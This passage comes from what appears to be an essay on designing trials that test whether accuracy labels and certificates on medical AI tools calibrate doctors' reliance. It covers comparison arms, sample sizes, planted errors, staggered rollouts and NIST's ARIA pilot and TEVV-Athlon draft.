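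Kunar and colleagues suggest that disclosure may have led to overtrust, but they also consider the opposite explanation, that people who knew the system was poor stopped using it. The second explanation seems to fit the false alarms better. People who used the 33% system without knowing its accuracy raised fewer false alarms than people with no AI, while those who knew its accuracy did not differ significantly from people with no AI, perhaps because they ignored the boxes. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of the system, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

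The wording of the disclosure may also have confused people. "83%" was the share of cancers that the system marked. The system also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms, and only 10 of its 58 boxes, or 17%, marked a cancer. Somebody who thought "83%" meant that a box was right 83% of the time would have trusted each box far too much. A standard that required "accuracy" without saying which kind could cause the same misunderstanding.

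The experiment has other limits. Cancer appeared in 6% of the images, a much higher rate than in real screening. The participants knew less than radiologists do, and the researchers didn't preregister their analysis. But the design is sound, and a trial of a real label could build on it.

### What to compare the label with

A comparison with no label can't show why a label works. People might respond to its official look, to the accuracy figure, or to the way the standard presents that figure. Separating these explanations takes four versions:

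| Version | On the good tool | On the poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Product name only | Product name only |
| Empty label | "Registered AI product" | "Registered AI product" |
| Plain figure | "Right for 80 of 100 test patients" | "Right for 40 of 100 test patients" |
| Standard's label | The figure in the required format, with test conditions and known weaknesses | The same format, with the poor tool's results |

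If the empty label raises reliance as much as the standard's label does, and by the same amount for both tools, doctors are responding to the presence of a label rather than its content. If the plain figure calibrates doctors' trust as well as the full label does, the rest of the label adds nothing for users. The standard might still be worthwhile, because without it the vendor of the poor tool would have little reason to publish the figure. But the committee could make the label much shorter.

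A trial of a certificate needs a slightly different design, because the poor tool shouldn't be certified. Researchers would compare a market where only tools that pass an audit carry the certificate with a market where no tool does. They should also certify some poor tools, at the rate real auditors would be expected to do so by mistake, since a trial with perfect auditing would overstate the benefit.

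Lane points out that the right comparison may be a different standard or current practice. Once Article 13 of the AI Act applies, for instance, European hospitals will receive accuracy figures in the instructions for high-risk tools. A new label would then have to improve on those instructions, and a trial that compared it with no information would overstate its benefit.

### Who takes part, and for how long

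The trial should recruit the people who will use the tool and give them the training they would normally get. If the vendor gives doctors a two-hour course, doctors in every group should take it, or the researchers might mistake the effect of the course for the effect of the label. Trials like this are rare. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, few that recruited experts, and only two about medicine. The laboratory studies had 72 participants on average.

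The doctors' decisions also need to have consequences. A trial can begin with photographs of past patients whose biopsy results are known, and pay doctors less the more harm their mistakes would have caused. If the label passes that test, a second stage can follow doctors in clinics, where they see real patients, get interrupted and have other people waiting. Lane similarly recommends starting any evaluation with a feasibility study, since full trials can be very expensive.

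Doctors may stop noticing a label after a few months, so the researchers should measure reliance over time, perhaps in the first week, after a month and after three months. They should also test what happens when a tool's accuracy changes. Halfway through the stage with past patients, they could lower the good tool's accuracy from 80% to 50%, correct the label at once for half of the doctors, and leave the old label in place for another month for the rest. The difference between the two groups would show how much harm an outdated label does. If the doctors with the corrected label still rely on the tool as much as before, updating labels faster won't protect patients.

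Effects may differ between groups of users. An accuracy figure might help a newly qualified doctor but add little to what a dermatologist already knows from experience, and a label in English may not help someone who struggles to read English. To detect a difference in effect between two equally large groups, a trial needs about four times as many participants as it needs to detect an overall effect of the same size.

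Detecting even the overall effect can take a large trial. If each doctor made one decision, about 80 doctors in each of the four original groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a calibration effect of 30 points, using the conventional test for statistical significance. Detecting an effect of 10 points would take about 760 doctors in each group, or roughly 3,000 altogether. Asking each doctor for more decisions helps only to a limited extent, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, 50 decisions by one doctor give only as much information as eight or nine by different doctors.

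### What to measure, and when to decide

Asking people whether they value a label is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Tausch and colleagues cite survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification or similar designations very important in choosing one, but certification hardly affected trust in the researchers' own experiment. Labels on content can also have little effect on behaviour. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that messages labelled as the work of an expert AI persuaded people about as well as unlabelled ones.

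Trust scores can also mislead in the other direction. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, who told people about the capabilities and limitations of self-driving vehicles. The information raised trust in both high- and low-capability vehicles, and it reduced accidents with the low-capability ones, perhaps because people knew when to take over. If the researchers had measured only trust, the result would have looked like persuasion and they would have missed the main benefit.

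The main outcome should therefore be the quality of decisions, with separate counts of the wrong answers people accept and the right answers they reject. The trial should also measure harm separately, because a missed melanoma is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and it should measure time. If the calibrating label added 30 seconds per patient, doctors would spend 50 more minutes on every 100 patients to get three more diagnoses right. That may be worthwhile for skin cancer but not for mild acne.

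Researchers should preregister these choices by publishing the plan before they collect any data. Otherwise they can try several outcomes and report only the one that came out well. The plan should name the main outcome, the groups of users to compare and the smallest effect that would justify the standard. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* set its smallest effect that would matter at 0.15 standard deviations. By that rule, the drop of 0.11 in trust in the adviser's performance was too small to matter, even though it was statistically significant. The sycophancy and impact labels also lowered moral trust in the adviser, by 0.18 and 0.16, just over the threshold.

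With a threshold, a trial can also refute the claim. Suppose the committee decides in advance that a calibration effect below 10 points isn't worth the cost. If the trial estimates the effect at 3 points, with a plausible range from −2 to 8, the label has failed. If the range runs from −15 to 21, the trial was too small to show whether the label meets the threshold.

### When errors are rare

Researchers will have plenty of the poor tool's mistakes to study, but may have too few from a good one. If each output has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that someone sees 100 outputs without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Those people may seem perfectly careful or perfectly trusting, but the researchers won't learn how they would handle a mistake.

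Collecting 200 faulty cases at that rate takes about 20,000 case reviews. At two minutes each, that is nearly 670 hours of doctors' time. Even then, with 100 faulty cases from doctors with the label and 100 from doctors without it, the estimated difference in overreliance would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The trial couldn't reliably distinguish a label that cut overreliance from 50% to 40% from one that did nothing.

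The Patriot's testers had a similar problem. If the software mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, as in the earlier hypothetical, there would have been a 97% chance that 300 simulated flights showed no such mistake.

Researchers can plant errors to get more faulty cases from the same number of trials. Adding four planted errors to every 100 outputs would raise the error rate from 1% to about 5%, and 4,000 trials would then be enough. But the label in the trial has to describe the tool with the planted errors included. If the label still reads "99% accurate" when the tool is right about 95% of the time, a doctor who believes it will seem to overtrust the tool because the researchers misled her.

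How often errors occur also affects how people look for them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when targets appeared in 2% of images than in 50%. At the lower rate, people were less willing to report a target and quicker to decide that there was none. A label that seems to help doctors catch errors when they occur in one case in two may therefore fail when they occur in one in 100.

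Airports already plant rare events on a large scale. Security software adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real luggage, and tells screeners at once when they spot one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. The paper also investigates whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. If planted errors also made every doctor in a trial of a label more vigilant, doctors without the label might catch nearly as many mistakes as doctors with it, and the label would look useless. Planting errors at two rates, such as 2% and 5%, would show whether the label's effect depends on how often errors appear.

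Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the airport images had visible flaws or showed implausible situations, which could make the method less effective. The best errors to plant for an AI tool are ones it has actually made. Researchers can collect these cases and show them more often than they would normally occur, instead of inventing mistakes that a doctor might recognise as fake.

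A planted diagnosis could send a patient home with cancer, whereas a planted image of a gun harms nobody because the screener learns straight away that the gun isn't there. Researchers should therefore use past cases wherever possible. If they plant an error during live work, the software must reveal it before anyone acts on the diagnosis, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial. Doctors should agree in advance to see some deliberate errors without knowing which cases contain them. This will make them somewhat more alert than usual, but the alternative is to deceive them about a tool they use on patients. Doctors also need to know whether their employer will see their individual results, since people who expect a review may reject good advice.

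### Standards already in force

The best time to test a label is while it is being introduced, because once a law requires it everywhere, researchers can no longer withhold it from a control group. If 12 hospitals are due to adopt a label, a health service could draw lots to decide which three start in January, which three in April, and so on until October. Until the last three start, researchers could compare hospitals that have the label with those that don't, and every hospital would still get it. The random order matters because keen hospitals might otherwise go first and make the label look better than it is.

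If the label wasn't introduced at random, researchers can compare how hospitals with and without it change over time. Suppose doctors in hospitals with the label accepted 40% of wrong advice before it was introduced and 28% a year later, a fall of 12 points. If doctors were becoming more careful anyway, the label didn't cause all of that fall. In similar hospitals without the label, the figure fell from 38% to 33%, or 5 points. The label's estimated effect is the difference, a reduction of 7 points. To test calibration, researchers would make the same comparison separately for good and poor tools.

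The method works only if results at both sets of hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the label. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether results changed by similar amounts in earlier years. Lane warns that organisations that adopt voluntary standards may differ from those that don't. A hospital that insists on labelled tools may also train its staff better, so its results might have improved faster even without the label.

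Such comparisons can detect an effect that a trial with fixed tools would miss. A compulsory accuracy figure might embarrass the vendor of the poor tool into improving or withdrawing it. Patients would then benefit even if no doctor read the label, so researchers would need to track the tools' accuracy to distinguish the effect of better tools from that of better judgement by doctors.

The EU's AI Act offers one natural comparison, because its main duties will cover systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring, eight months before they cover AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The comparison would be weak, since recruiters and doctors do different work and vendors may comply early. Researchers would also need to start collecting measurements soon, before the first duties begin in December 2027.

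Lane notes that evaluations using existing data can be quite cheap. As an example of a budget, Lane cites a US task force that recommended $5 million a year for the outside evaluation of a national AI research resource. The resource was expected to cost $2.6 billion over six years, so the evaluation would take a little over 1% of the total.

### What NIST's ARIA pilot could contribute

NIST has already tested some of the parts such a trial would need in ARIA, its programme for assessing AI applications in use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around people's diets, or plan trips.

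The pilot tested the applications in three ways, each of which would be useful in a trial of a standard. In model testing, testers used a fixed set of prompts to check whether the application did what its developer claimed. Researchers could use such results to choose a good system and a poor one. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by recommending food that a user was allergic to. Researchers could plant similar failures in a trial as realistic errors. In field testing, ordinary users worked with the application and then answered questions about it.

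*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) included a measure close to calibration. Trained assessors would judge how often an application had revealed a spoiler, users would say how often they thought it had, and researchers would compare the two. A user who noticed no spoilers when the assessors found many would have too high an opinion of the application.

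However, the pilot's summary scores, which run from 0 to 10 with higher scores meaning more risk, average the assessors' and users' scores. In the example results from NIST (2025), the field test of a meal planner scored 3.56 from assessors and 2.03 from users, for an average of 2.80. An application that assessors scored 8 and users scored 2 would average 5, the same as one that both scored 5, even though the first would have badly misled its users. NIST prints both scores, so readers can still see the gap, but the two scores come from different questions and aren't directly comparable.

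The field test also recorded intentions more than actions. Users rated the statements "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application" from 1 to 4 and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but nobody checked whether they did. The tasks were deliberately harmless, with television spoilers used in place of dangerous information, so the answers are weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake could hurt someone.

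Even these simple tasks didn't always have a clear answer. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, NIST's annotators chose "unable to determine" 111 times. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, doesn't rank the models because the pilot scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. A trial that needs one good system and one poor one would therefore need another way to establish which is which.

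ARIA also wasn't designed to test a standard. The published instructions for field testers don't divide them into groups with and without a label. Applications had to return to the same starting state for every session, which would help researchers keep quality constant but excludes updates. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) envisaged later field tests with several thousand people "under test or control conditions", over multiple sessions, which would have come much closer to testing a standard. NIST now lists ARIA as completed work, with results from the pilot and a manual for planning similar evaluations.

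### TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026, NIST published a draft of a more general framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment. The organisation starts from its objectives and puts its AI systems through a series of "Events", using "Tools" to collect data. The data feed into "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

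A hospital could probably fit the whole trial of the skin tool into this structure. Diagnosing past patients with and without the label would be an Event, the software that records doctors' first and final answers would be a Tool, and overreliance would be a Block. But the framework is flexible enough that another hospital could choose a trust questionnaire and no control group, and the two results would not be comparable. NIST's summary of the draft mentions neither a comparison group nor a required measure of reliance, and a standard for calibrated trust would need to specify both.

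The summary also presents thorough assessment as a way to "build trust and encourage adoption". An organisation whose goal was adoption would prefer the persuasive label. If half the tools were good and half were poor, doctors who saw that label would follow their tool 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.5% for doctors who saw the label that helped them avoid the poor tool.
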